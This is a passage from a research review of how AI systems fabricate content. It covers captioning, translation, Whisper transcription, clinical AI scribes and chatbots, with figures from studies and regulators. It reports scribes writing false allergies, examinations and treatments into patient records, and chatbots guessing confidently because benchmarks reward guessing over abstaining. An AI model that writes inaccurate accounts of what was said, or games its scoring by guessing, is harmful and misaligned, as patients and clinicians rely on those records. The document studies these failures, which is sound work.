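Zohrabi and colleagues then used these scores to choose or edit captions in three ways. On average, 19.4% of the resulting captions mentioned an absent object. This rose to 22.0% when the scores left out the detailed attention signals, and to 36.1% when they left out position and repetition. Attention therefore adds something after controlling for position, but much less than position and repetition do.

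### What an attention weight leaves out

Even within a single head, an attention weight shows only how much of a vector enters an average. The vector's effect also depends on its size and direction. For example, a vector of length 0.1 with a weight of 0.8 would contribute a vector of length 0.08, while a vector of length 2 with a weight of 0.2 would contribute one of length 0.4.

Cross-attention in translation models often puts a large weight on the source's end-of-sentence marker, whose vector is close to zero. Ferrando and colleagues found that when this weight is high, the decoder takes more of its information from the text it has already written. The marker appears to let the decoder skip the source. Adding up the attention on source tokens would therefore overstate how much the decoder uses the source.

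They also checked how well each measure matched source words to their translations. The error rate against human alignments was 47.7% for attention weights and 38.8% for their own contribution scores. When Xu and colleagues replaced the relevance scores in their hallucination classifier with attention weights, its AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.701 for German–English and from 0.965 to 0.686 for English–Chinese.

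A model can also use the right part of the input and still misstate it. Onyshchuk and colleagues used their attention measures to identify unfaithful summaries, but the balanced accuracy was only 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. They argue that summarization models often find the right passage and then distort it.

### Strengthening the influence of the image

Changing the balance between image and text provides better evidence of cause than measuring attention. To do this, Yang and colleagues shortened the model's stored record of the text. At each step, their method, also called IKOD, merges neighbouring text entries into averages and leaves the image entries intact, so the image gets a larger share of the attention. It then adds the resulting logits to the ordinary ones:

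l = l_ordinary + α × l_merged

Across the eight models, the average share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 10.1% to about 8%. The average caption grew from 153 to 171 words, so the improvement didn't come from shorter captions. But the method can also make a model miss real objects. LLaVA-OneVision mentioned 59.7% of the objects in the images with the method, down from 65.7% without it.

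Yang and colleagues also varied the method:

| Version | Mentioned objects that are absent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 10.1% |
| Merging around the text entries with least image attention | 8.0% |
| Merging around the text entries with most image attention | 8.4% |
| Merging around evenly spaced text entries | 8.4% |
| Merged prediction alone, without the ordinary one | 8.5% |

The method kept most of its benefit when it ignored each word's attention to the image. This supports the idea that the accumulated text contributes to fabrication, but it is little evidence that words with low image attention contribute more than others. Subtracting the merged prediction instead of adding it lowered the average F1 score on POPE's yes-or-no questions from 87.0% to 79.3%.

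Results for other methods are less consistent. VCD compares predictions for the real image with predictions for a distorted one. NoLan makes a similar comparison, but uses no image in place of the distorted one. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues found that VCD slightly reduced the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image, from 15.4% to 14.9%, while Yang and colleagues found that it raised the share from 15.9% to 17.0%. Liu and colleagues also found that the image had more influence with VCD than with ordinary decoding, but that its influence still fell sharply after the first fifth of the caption.

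Fabrication can also fall without any change in how much the model relies on the image relative to the text. Zohrabi and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 generate five candidate continuations at a time and kept the one that HaloProbe scored best. Of the final captions, 25.2% mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 52.0% for ordinary beam search, and the F1 score for objects rose from 74.6% to 76.1%. The model could therefore already produce more accurate captions with its usual use of the image.

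## Reports from clinical note-taking

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript, usually labelled by speaker. A large language model then rewrites the transcript as a note, often under four headings: what the patient reported, what the doctor observed, the assessment and the plan. The doctor should check the draft before it enters the patient's record.

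The recogniser can invent a sentence, which the language model then treats as part of the conversation, or the language model can write something the transcript doesn't support. Wrong speaker labels also cause errors. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, gives the example of a system recording a doctor's question as the patient's statement. Most reports from clinics describe only the finished note, so they don't show which step went wrong.

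### The Associated Press investigation

In October 2024, the Associated Press published *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), which drew on interviews with more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers who had worked with Whisper. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found hallucinations in eight out of ten transcripts he inspected. An engineer found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

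These figures are far higher than the roughly 1% that Koenecke and colleagues found in segments averaging 11 seconds, but the Michigan figure may mostly reflect the length of the meetings. At a rate of 1% per segment, about 80% of half-hour meetings would contain a fabrication if errors were independent. The developers' figures are harder to interpret, because the article doesn't state how long their recordings were or what they counted.

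More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based scribe made by Nabla, which estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits. Nabla said it had fine-tuned the tool on medical language. It also said it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem. OpenAI said it continually studied how to reduce hallucinations. It already advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts".

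The article's examples of invented text, including a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics", come from research recordings, not from patients' notes. Outsiders couldn't look for similar cases in Nabla's transcripts because the tool erased the audio for what the company called "data safety reasons". A reviewer can still compare a note with its transcript, but the only way to check whether the transcript itself contains invented sentences is to ask the doctor and patient what they remember.

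Nabla isn't unusual in discarding audio. Digital Rights Watch (2026), in *Off the Record*, reviewed the data policies of seven scribe companies operating in Australia and found that most, if not all, say they discard audio as soon as they have transcribed it. This protects patients' privacy but makes errors harder to trace. None of the Australian companies publicly named the AI models behind their products, so doctors there can't tell whether findings about Whisper apply to the scribe they use.

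### Three scribes and 142 consultations

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. Fifty-seven were UK recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C received audio, while Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation. The scribes produced 565 notes.

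A language model searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Two models from different companies then reviewed each of those, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 remaining findings represent about 265 distinct errors, because different searches often found the same one. The findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

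That figure is not a hallucination rate. Additions made up 29% of the findings, wrong statements 34% and omissions 23%, with the rest misplaced or unclassified. Many of the additions and wrong statements do fit the definition of fabrication used here:

| In the consultation | In the note | Scribe |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | A definite aspirin allergy | B |
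| The patient's name is inaudible | "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug | C |
| The doctor speaks to the patient by telephone | Findings from a physical examination | B and C |
| The clinic still has to arrange a heart tracing | A heart tracing performed that day | C |

In the first two cases, the scribe filled a gap in the audio with something specific, as Whisper does when it writes a stock phrase over noise. But the published findings don't show whether the recogniser or the language model supplied the missing words.

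The test gave the scribes no patient records, which in a real clinic might have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

The instructions to the reviewing models made a much bigger difference. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes and had one of the models review the possible errors again, keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% under the original procedure to 96.5%. Neither figure is the true rate, since the two reviews used different standards for what counts as an error worth reporting.

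Human checks don't settle which standard is better. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample, but also accepted all 13 rejected candidates that the team had mixed in. The reviewing models may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever they were shown. The authors sell tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, although they released their prompts and used none of their own products for the measurements.

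### A splint that nobody applied

One of the errors shows that a note can be false even when the transcript is perfect. A clinician suggests a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then says "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note reads "Thumb spica applied".

Scribe A had received the conversation as text, including the correction, so a speech recogniser can't have caused the error. The language model recorded the treatment that the clinician had withdrawn, and it described a proposal as something already done. Ji and colleagues would call this an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source.

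A transcription error could have produced the same note. Suppose that a recogniser drops the word "not":

| Step that fails | Speech | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | "not a thumb spica" | "a thumb spica" | "Thumb spica applied" |
| Note-writing | "not a thumb spica" | "not a thumb spica" | "Thumb spica applied" |

Someone who has only the note can't tell whether an error came from transcription or from note-writing. Checking the note against the transcript can reveal a note-writing error, but a transcription error appears in both and can only be found by listening to the recording.

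The right remedy depends on the cause. A voice activity detector can keep silent audio from reaching the recogniser, but it can't stop a language model from misreading a correction. A program that checks whether the note's words appear in the transcript would miss this error, because "thumb spica" does appear there.

All the findings about the splint came from one consultation, although Scribe B made the same mistake. A related error, recording planned tests as already done, occurred in 11 consultations and with all three scribes.

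### Measuring the two steps separately

Scribe A worked from text, so its results give a rough measure of errors in the note-writing step alone. Of its notes, 21.3% had at least one error, but half of the errors were omissions of diagnoses or advice about work, so a smaller share of notes contained fabrications.

The scribes that received audio had rates about twice as high, at 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. The whole gap can't be attributed to transcription, because the products also differ in how they write notes. A fairer test would compare the notes that the same scribe produces from a recording of a consultation and from an accurate transcript of it.

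Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, also studied the note-writing step. Fifty doctors examined 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models. Fox and colleagues report that the study found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a scribe company, so this isn't an independent assessment.

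The 1.47% is a rate per sentence, which is partly why it is so much lower than 31.3%. At that rate, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain a hallucination, again assuming independent errors. This doesn't mean the two studies agree, because Fox and colleagues also counted omissions and used a different standard of review. Differences like these help explain why the published hallucination rates cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

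In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to 272 simulated consultations to isolate the effect of transcription. Whisper large-v3 transcribed each version, and one language model, with fixed settings, turned the transcripts into notes. Another model compared the notes with physician-checked facts and labelled a note unsafe if it contained an error that could plausibly increase the risk to the patient.

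Mild background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of unsafe notes roughly doubled, from 13.6% to about 27%. Only the audio had changed, so the increase must have come from the transcripts. In one example, a patient says they don't see a larger circular rash, but Whisper drops the "don't" and the note records a symptom the patient had denied. In another, the transcript adds a question about blood in the stool and the statement "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug) to a remark about a sore ankle.

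The 13.6% for clean audio is harder to interpret. Those consultations also passed through Whisper, so the figure combines errors from both steps. It also includes omissions and wrong numbers, not just fabrications.

Jiang and colleagues then made the language model support important statements with exact quotations from the transcript, and a program deleted any quotation that didn't match. With strong background noise, this quotation check and a second check by the model cut the share of unsafe notes from about 40% to 33%. Checking quotations can remove claims that the language model invented, but if Whisper invented "I take Metformin", the quotation will match because the sentence is in the transcript.

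A better transcript doesn't guarantee a better note. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) rated the transcripts and notes of six products separately in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. One product had a "good" transcript and an "excellent" note, while another had the reverse.

### Errors that patients noticed

Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, investigated AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that people chose to send in. One patient, who worked in healthcare, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The clinic eventually corrected it but called it a typo. Another patient found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier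 ones.

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further cases that Healthwatch collected. In one, the scribe left "null" out of the test result "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a kind of nerve damage, and the patient was told they had the condition. In another, the scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. In a third, it recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

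The similar drug name suggests a mishearing, but the missing "null" could come from either step. The Prozac case is harder to explain. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* notes that some scribes also receive information from the patient's health record. If this one did, the drug might have come from an old medication list. The statement about the consultation would still be false, but the scribe wouldn't have invented the drug.

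These stories are good evidence that errors get past the doctor's review and reach patients. They can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many consultations they represent. People with a bad experience may be more likely to write in, which would make errors look more common than they are. But nearly 90% of the poll's respondents with a recent appointment weren't aware of a scribe being used, and patients who don't know about a scribe are unlikely to report its mistakes. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes.

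### Harm and the doctor's review

The best figures from real appointments come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost et al., 2026), which reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis. According to *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026), 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They reported 41 hallucinations, so at most 11.5% of the reviewed notes contained one. In 19 notes (5.3%), they found errors that could pose a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected.

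That measures potential harm, not injuries. The physicians were also judging their own notes, and may have missed errors they had overlooked the first time.

Simulated consultations are better for finding a scribe's errors, because researchers know what was said and can give several products the same conversation. Ontario's Auditor General examined such tests of 20 approved scribes. According to SmarterArticles, nine fabricated information, such as referrals that hadn't happened, and 12 recorded the wrong drug. But these tests can't measure harm, since no patient is treated based on the notes. They also don't show how often errors occur in ordinary clinics, where conversations are longer and messier.

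Ontario officials responded that they knew of no reports of patient harm, with more than 5,000 physicians using AI scribes. This is weak reassurance, since a false allergy in a scribe's note could lead a doctor to choose a less suitable drug months later without anyone connecting the choice to the scribe.

Any estimate of added harm also needs a comparison with notes written by people. Fox and colleagues cite a company's evaluation of its own scribe, in which reviewers marked hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The company had an interest in the result, and the reviewers may have counted minor discrepancies, since they flagged a fifth of physicians' notes. The comparison still illustrates why a scribe's error rate isn't the same as the number of errors it adds.

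British regulators rely heavily on doctors to review the notes. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK medicines and devices regulator, calls hallucination a well-known behaviour of generative AI, but does not class scribes as medical devices if they only transcribe or summarise a conversation for a clinician to check. The Royal College of Physicians has expressed concern about that decision. NHS England tells health services to ask suppliers for evidence about errors and omissions and to audit their own notes, but Fox and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for calculating an error rate.

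It's also unclear how many errors doctors catch. Fox and colleagues cite another company's study in which clinicians working without assistance found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed a lot or the automated reviewer raised many false alarms. Researchers could test this by giving doctors notes with known errors and a realistic amount of time to check them. Fox and colleagues propose such a study using their own set of consultations.

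## Whether chatbots fabricate by the same mechanism

The language model in a clinical scribe can record a splint that nobody applied, and a chatbot built on the same kind of model can invent someone's date of birth. People call both errors hallucinations, but the scribe's input contained the whole conversation, while the chatbot was given only a name and had to produce the date from what it had learned in training.

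One view is that speech recognizers and chatbots both fabricate when a language-model prior fills a gap in the evidence, such as a silent recording or a person's birthday that is missing from the training data.

Barański and colleagues suggest that "confabulation" is usually a better analogy for a chatbot's falsehoods, and that "hallucination" better fits false perception of an input in speech recognition, translation and computer vision. In people, this is the difference between misremembering a conversation and hearing a voice in an empty room. Their distinction is about terminology, and they don't test it. They attribute hallucination to overreliance on training patterns, overconfidence and unreliable training data, all of which could also make a chatbot "misremember".

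### Broad and narrow senses of confabulation

Researchers use "confabulation" in more than one sense. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of research on Claude, the word means generating a plausible but untrue response. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it only for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge to support them, which can change when someone repeats the question.

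In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example that fits both definitions. They asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

A chatbot that repeats the same popular myth every time would not be confabulating in the narrow sense, because it learned the myth from its training text. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites such misconceptions as a reason not to assume that every wrong answer is a random guess.

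Whisper's fabrications, like a chatbot's, can change from one run to the next. Koenecke and colleagues looked for them by comparing two runs, because they expected invented text to differ. But a stock phrase such as "thank you" could easily appear in both runs, so agreement between runs is probably a weaker sign of accuracy for Whisper than for a chatbot giving a date.

### Facts that appear once in training

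*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a model that learns to predict text well will make some false statements, even if all its training text is true. One example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictive model should give such sentences a reasonable probability, since people write them. But one that the model makes up will almost certainly be false.

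The proof concerns calibrated models. If a calibrated model gives a group of statements the same probability, that probability equals their average frequency in real text.

Suppose ten training documents each state one fact. One fact appears four times, another three times, and three more once each. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the share of documents whose fact appears only once to estimate the probability that the next document will state a new fact. Here that share is 3/10, or 30%. A calibrated model should therefore assign about 30% of its probability to statements absent from its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so most of the 30% goes to false statements.

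Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F / H − 7 / √n

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents, n. F is the number of true facts of this kind, and H is the number of similar false statements. Ten documents are too few for the bound to be useful, because 7/√10 is about 2.2. With a million documents, 300,000 once-only facts, a million false statements for every true one and a miscalibration of 0.05, the bound is 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 24%.

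The bound covers only arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. Arithmetic follows rules, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. Kalai and Vempala also think that most books and articles appear in training data more than once, so the bound doesn't explain why chatbots invent references. A model might do that because it has too little capacity to store all the real ones.

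Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reached a similar result without assuming calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same assumptions about facts, a model that innovates will very probably also hallucinate, and more training data alone can't prevent this.

These proofs assume that a model has no way to tell true statements from false ones when they are absent from its training data. That assumption fails for a speech recogniser, which constantly writes sentences it has never seen and gets most of them right because the audio indicates what to write. Kalai and Vempala similarly see no clear statistical reason why a model must fabricate when translating or summarising, since checking the output against the source could filter out the errors.

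The argument is less convincing when the source is unclear. If a patient mumbles a name, the recording may fit several names equally well, just as a chatbot's training data may fit many birthdays. A recogniser that always writes a name will sometimes write the wrong one. But it could mark the word as inaudible, and a listener could check the recording to confirm that it is.

The statistical theory has some experimental support. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucination by deliberately making a model miscalibrated, so that it concentrated on facts it had learned well. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that, in simulations, changing the novelty of the training facts affected hallucination as the theory predicts. But simulations can't show how many of a commercial chatbot's errors the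 theory explains.

Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". For questions with one correct answer and at least K wrong ones, it becomes

error rate ≥ s − 2 / K − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − miscalibration

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once. For birthdays, K is 364. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the error rate is at least 18% minus any miscalibration. With only a million examples, the minimum falls to about 8%, so the paper's summary that 20% of once-only facts means at least 20% hallucination applies only to very large datasets.

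### Scores that reward guessing

These bounds describe models after pretraining, when they have only learned to predict text. Developers then train them further, in a stage called post-training, to answer questions better and give fewer false answers. This usually makes them less calibrated, which weakens the bounds. For example, a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

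Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots still guess because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so it is better not to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit.

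Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects a simple remedy for hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA twice, compared the two answers to each question, and declined to reply if the answers disagreed. This reduced the number of right answers as well as wrong ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

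They then told the models how much credit they would get for declining to answer. The remedy now improved every model's score at every penalty, including a penalty of zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. When the penalty for an error was three or nine times the credit for a correct answer, all four models had negative scores without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

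The experiment shows that the choice of scoring rule affects which model looks best, but not that scoring rules caused the models to guess. Testing that would require training similar models under different rules. Rohrbach and colleagues did something close to this in captioning, and found more invented objects after training a model to maximise its CIDEr score.

Word error rate (WER) also rewards guessing when speech is unclear. If a recogniser can't make out a word, omitting it counts as one deletion and guessing wrongly counts as one substitution, so a wrong guess scores no worse than an omission and a correct one scores better. For silence, the incentive is the opposite, because an empty transcript has no errors and every invented word counts as an insertion. Scoring could therefore encourage Whisper to invent a name when a speaker mumbles one, but it doesn't explain why Whisper transcribes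 a silent recording as "thanks for watching". At most, test sets that contain only speech don't penalise that error.

### Signals for known and unknown names

A chatbot can avoid guessing only if it has some information about what it knows. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this information in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

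They used sparse autoencoders to split the models' activations into features, then scored each feature as a detector of unknown names:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

To find a feature for unknown names that worked across all four categories, the researchers chose the one with the highest minimum score. They found a feature for known names in the same way. In the smaller Gemma model, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name feature.

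To test whether the features affected the model's behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smaller Gemma. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly every time. Preventing the model from using that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the known-name feature reduced them only slightly. The larger Gemma and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

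The steering experiment gives much better evidence of causation than a probe would. But the steering was strong, about twice the size of the activations it changed, so the result may exaggerate the features' normal influence.

The features also affected the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name. These heads paid less attention to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them pay less attention to known names too. The researchers found the features in the base model, before post-training, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training may therefore have taught Gemma to use a signal it already had.

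Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which refusing to answer is the default. When the model recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses the refusal. Claude normally refuses to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented name, but when the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

Claude sometimes recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. Recognising the name can suppress the refusal, and Claude then makes up an answer. Anthropic cautions that its methods capture only part of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts.

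A model can also answer when its internal activations suggest that the answer may be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature in a small Gemma chat model that predicted which of the model's answers were wrong, with an AUC of 0.73. They had excluded refusals, so the model had answered in every case. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes a growing body of work on such gaps between what models represent and what they write. It also investigates which components contribute to the choice between answering and abstaining.

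### Comparing the failures

| | Transcribing, translating or captioning | Chatbot answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the truth lies | In the supplied input | In the world, and sometimes in the training data |
| A way to abstain | Whisper can leave a transcript empty, but ordinary training on images includes few examples of declining | Post-training often teaches the model to say it doesn't know |
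| Typical inventions | Stock phrases, loops, or objects that suit the scene | Specific claims that suit the question |
| Internal warning signs | Probes can separate speech from non-speech | Features separate known names from unknown ones |
| Main remedies | Removing silence, training on empty transcripts, comparing predictions with and without the input | Looking up facts, training to abstain, comparing repeated answers |

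The largest difference is whether the input contains the information needed to check the output. A listener can spot an invented sentence in a transcript by comparing it with the recording, but checking a birthday given by a chatbot requires a source other than the user's question. The chatbot's training data may not contain the date either, in which case using that data better would not recover it.

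Whisper and Gemma 2 both learned a way to avoid inventing text but didn't always use it. Whisper learned a no-speech token, and Gemma 2's developers included training examples that encouraged refusals. However, the no-speech token applies to a whole 30-second window, so Whisper can't use it to mark a single unclear word.

A single mechanism could produce both Whisper's stock phrases and chatbots' inventions, although the difference between them seems to favour separate mechanisms. Chatbots tend to invent details that match the question. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title about machine learning or algorithms. This difference could arise because silent recordings are much alike, so the prior favours the same text each time, while the most probable answer to a question varies with the question. Whisper's inventions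 can also be specific when there is speech to build on, as in the recipe that followed the remark about bread and peanut butter.

The internal signals look similar, but researchers have tested them to different degrees. Steering the features for known and unknown names changes whether a chatbot answers. In Claude, these features normally control refusals but sometimes give the wrong result. The evidence for the speech signal in Whisper's decoder comes only from a probe, so it isn't clear that Whisper has a usable warning that it fails to use.

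Some remedies work across these systems. Training a model to abstain can reduce fabrication over silence, about missing images and in answers from memory, but in each case the model may also abstain when it shouldn't, declining a question it should answer or leaving out words that someone said. Looking up facts gives a chatbot a source to work from, which a speech recogniser already has in the audio. A voice activity detector can check whether a recording contains speech, but there is no direct equivalent for a question about someone's birthday, because the wording doesn't reveal whether the training data contained the answer.

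### Predictions that could separate the two views

If misperceiving and misremembering both come from a shared prior about likely text, invented text should resemble what a model would write without the evidence, and weakening the prior should reduce fabrication. If they are separate failures, fixes for one should often do little for the other.

| Prediction | View that makes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
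| Inventions resemble the model's output without the input | Shared prior | NoLan supports this for images; results on source contribution in translation conflict |
| Weakening the prior reduces fabrication | Shared prior | It helped with yes-or-no questions about images, but a related method gave mixed results for captions |
| Post-training helps with supplied documents and memory to different degrees | Separate failures | OpenAI reported a larger improvement for supplied documents |
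| Changing known-name features doesn't affect invented transcripts | Separate failures | Ferrando and colleagues tested only factual questions |

The OpenAI result comes from a 2023 report that Kalai and Vempala cite. It fits their argument that errors are easier to avoid when the source is available. But it is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because the same training could act on a single mechanism and still help more when the model has a document to use.

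Chatbots do worse on facts that appear only once in their training data, and speech recognisers do worse on languages with little training data. This similarity doesn't show whether they fabricate by the same mechanism, because almost any explanation would predict it.

A better test would use one model for both tasks. Researchers could find features for known and unknown names in an audio model built on a chatbot, then strengthen the unknown-name feature while playing noise. If the model invented fewer words over noise without also missing more speech, the two failures would share at least part of a mechanism. Researchers would also need to test equally strong changes to random features, since steering can reduce fabrication just by damaging the model.

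### Documents, images and sound supplied to a chatbot

A chatbot that summarises a document can draw on both the document and its own memory. Kalai and Vempala call invented content in such a summary a closed-domain hallucination, and a false statement from memory an open-domain hallucination. Ji and colleagues draw a similar distinction between faithfulness and factuality.

An error can be both unfaithful and false, as when a chatbot adds a wrong date to a summary of a document that gives no date. That error may well come from the same process that produces a wrong birthday. The splint error was different because the note misused words that were in the transcript.

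A chatbot with a search tool is another mixed case. If the search finds the answer, the model mainly has to copy it correctly. If the search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess, as Kalai and colleagues point out. The model then answers from memory, as it would without search, but it could also misread the retrieved pages as support.

Questions about images nobody supplied also fall between the two failures. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, a model described a fracture in a missing X-ray, although it had no picture to misperceive, only a question. Kalai and Vempala give a text-only equivalent, a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". The only true continuation is one that rejects the premise, and such continuations are rare in training text.

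A model can also answer from memory when the image it was given shows something else. LLaVA counted seven dwarfs, the number in the story, in a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. Barański and colleagues' distinction doesn't settle what to call this error, because the model got the picture wrong by relying on memory.

Chatbots can also make mistakes about the user's own words. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3", although the word in the question has only one. They attribute the error to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because it receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and counted correctly.

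### Absent, unused and overridden evidence

These cases suggest sorting fabrications by what happened to the evidence, whatever the task:

| Evidence | With a supplied recording, text or image | With only a question |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | A scribe records an allergy when the patient's answer is inaudible | A chatbot gives a birthday that its training data never mentioned |
| Present but unused | A model writes a detached translation of a sentence it can translate | A chatbot miscounts the letters in a word |
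| Overridden | LLaVA counts seven dwarfs when the picture shows six | A chatbot says a pound of lead is heavier than a pound of feathers |

The feathers question comes from Kalai and colleagues, who suggest that some models get it wrong because the wording is unusual. The error is plausibly a case of overriding, since the question states both weights but people usually think of lead as heavier. Nobody can confirm this from the answer alone. The dwarfs example could also be a case of unused evidence, because LLaVA gave the same number with and without the picture.

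Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the input, as NoLan does, can show whether the model is failing to use the input or its prior is overriding it. If the probabilities are almost the same, the model isn't using the input. If the input makes the right answer more probable but another answer remains more probable still, the prior has overridden the input.

Suppose that the right answer to a question about an image is "no". NoLan doubles the effect of the image on the model's scores when α is 1:

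| Case | "Yes" without the image | "Yes" with the image | "Yes" after NoLan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Overridden | 80% | 60% | 36% |

NoLan doubles the image's effect on the answer, so it cannot correct an answer that the image did not affect. Sorting fabrications by whether the image had an effect would therefore predict which ones such methods can fix, and could help explain why the methods' results vary. Researchers could check this by measuring the image's effect before applying the correction, but they would need to set aside some questions in advance to choose the cut-off below which the image counts as having no effect.

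The division also fits the results on wrong images better than a division by task does. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model only on correct and black images, it stopped fabricating on black images but fabricated more often on wrong images of the right kind. The task was the same in both cases, but the model only had to detect that a black image contained no evidence, whereas it had to compare a wrong image with the question.

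Training a model to abstain when evidence is absent has also worked across several tasks, so the evidence available to the model is a better guide to remedies than the task is. The task is still a better guide to which errors are avoidable. A speech recogniser can get a clearly spoken name right by making better use of the audio, but a chatbot cannot work out a birthday from the question alone if it is missing from the training data.

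The division is harder to apply to memory. Researchers can remove a picture and run the model again, but they can't easily remove one fact from its weights. Asking for the fact in several ways can help. If a chatbot sometimes gives the right birthday, or picks it from a list more often than chance, it probably stored some evidence. If it never does either, the fact may be absent, or the questions may have failed to retrieve it.

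Silence is also hard to classify. Whisper's "thank you" could be a case of absent evidence, because there is no speech to transcribe, or of unused or overridden evidence, because silence indicates that nobody spoke. To help tell these apart, one could take the predictions Whisper makes before it writes any text and compare those for silence with the average for many speech recordings. If silence made an empty transcript much more probable but "thank you" was still more probable, the prior would have overridden the evidence. If silence made little difference, Whisper would not be using it.
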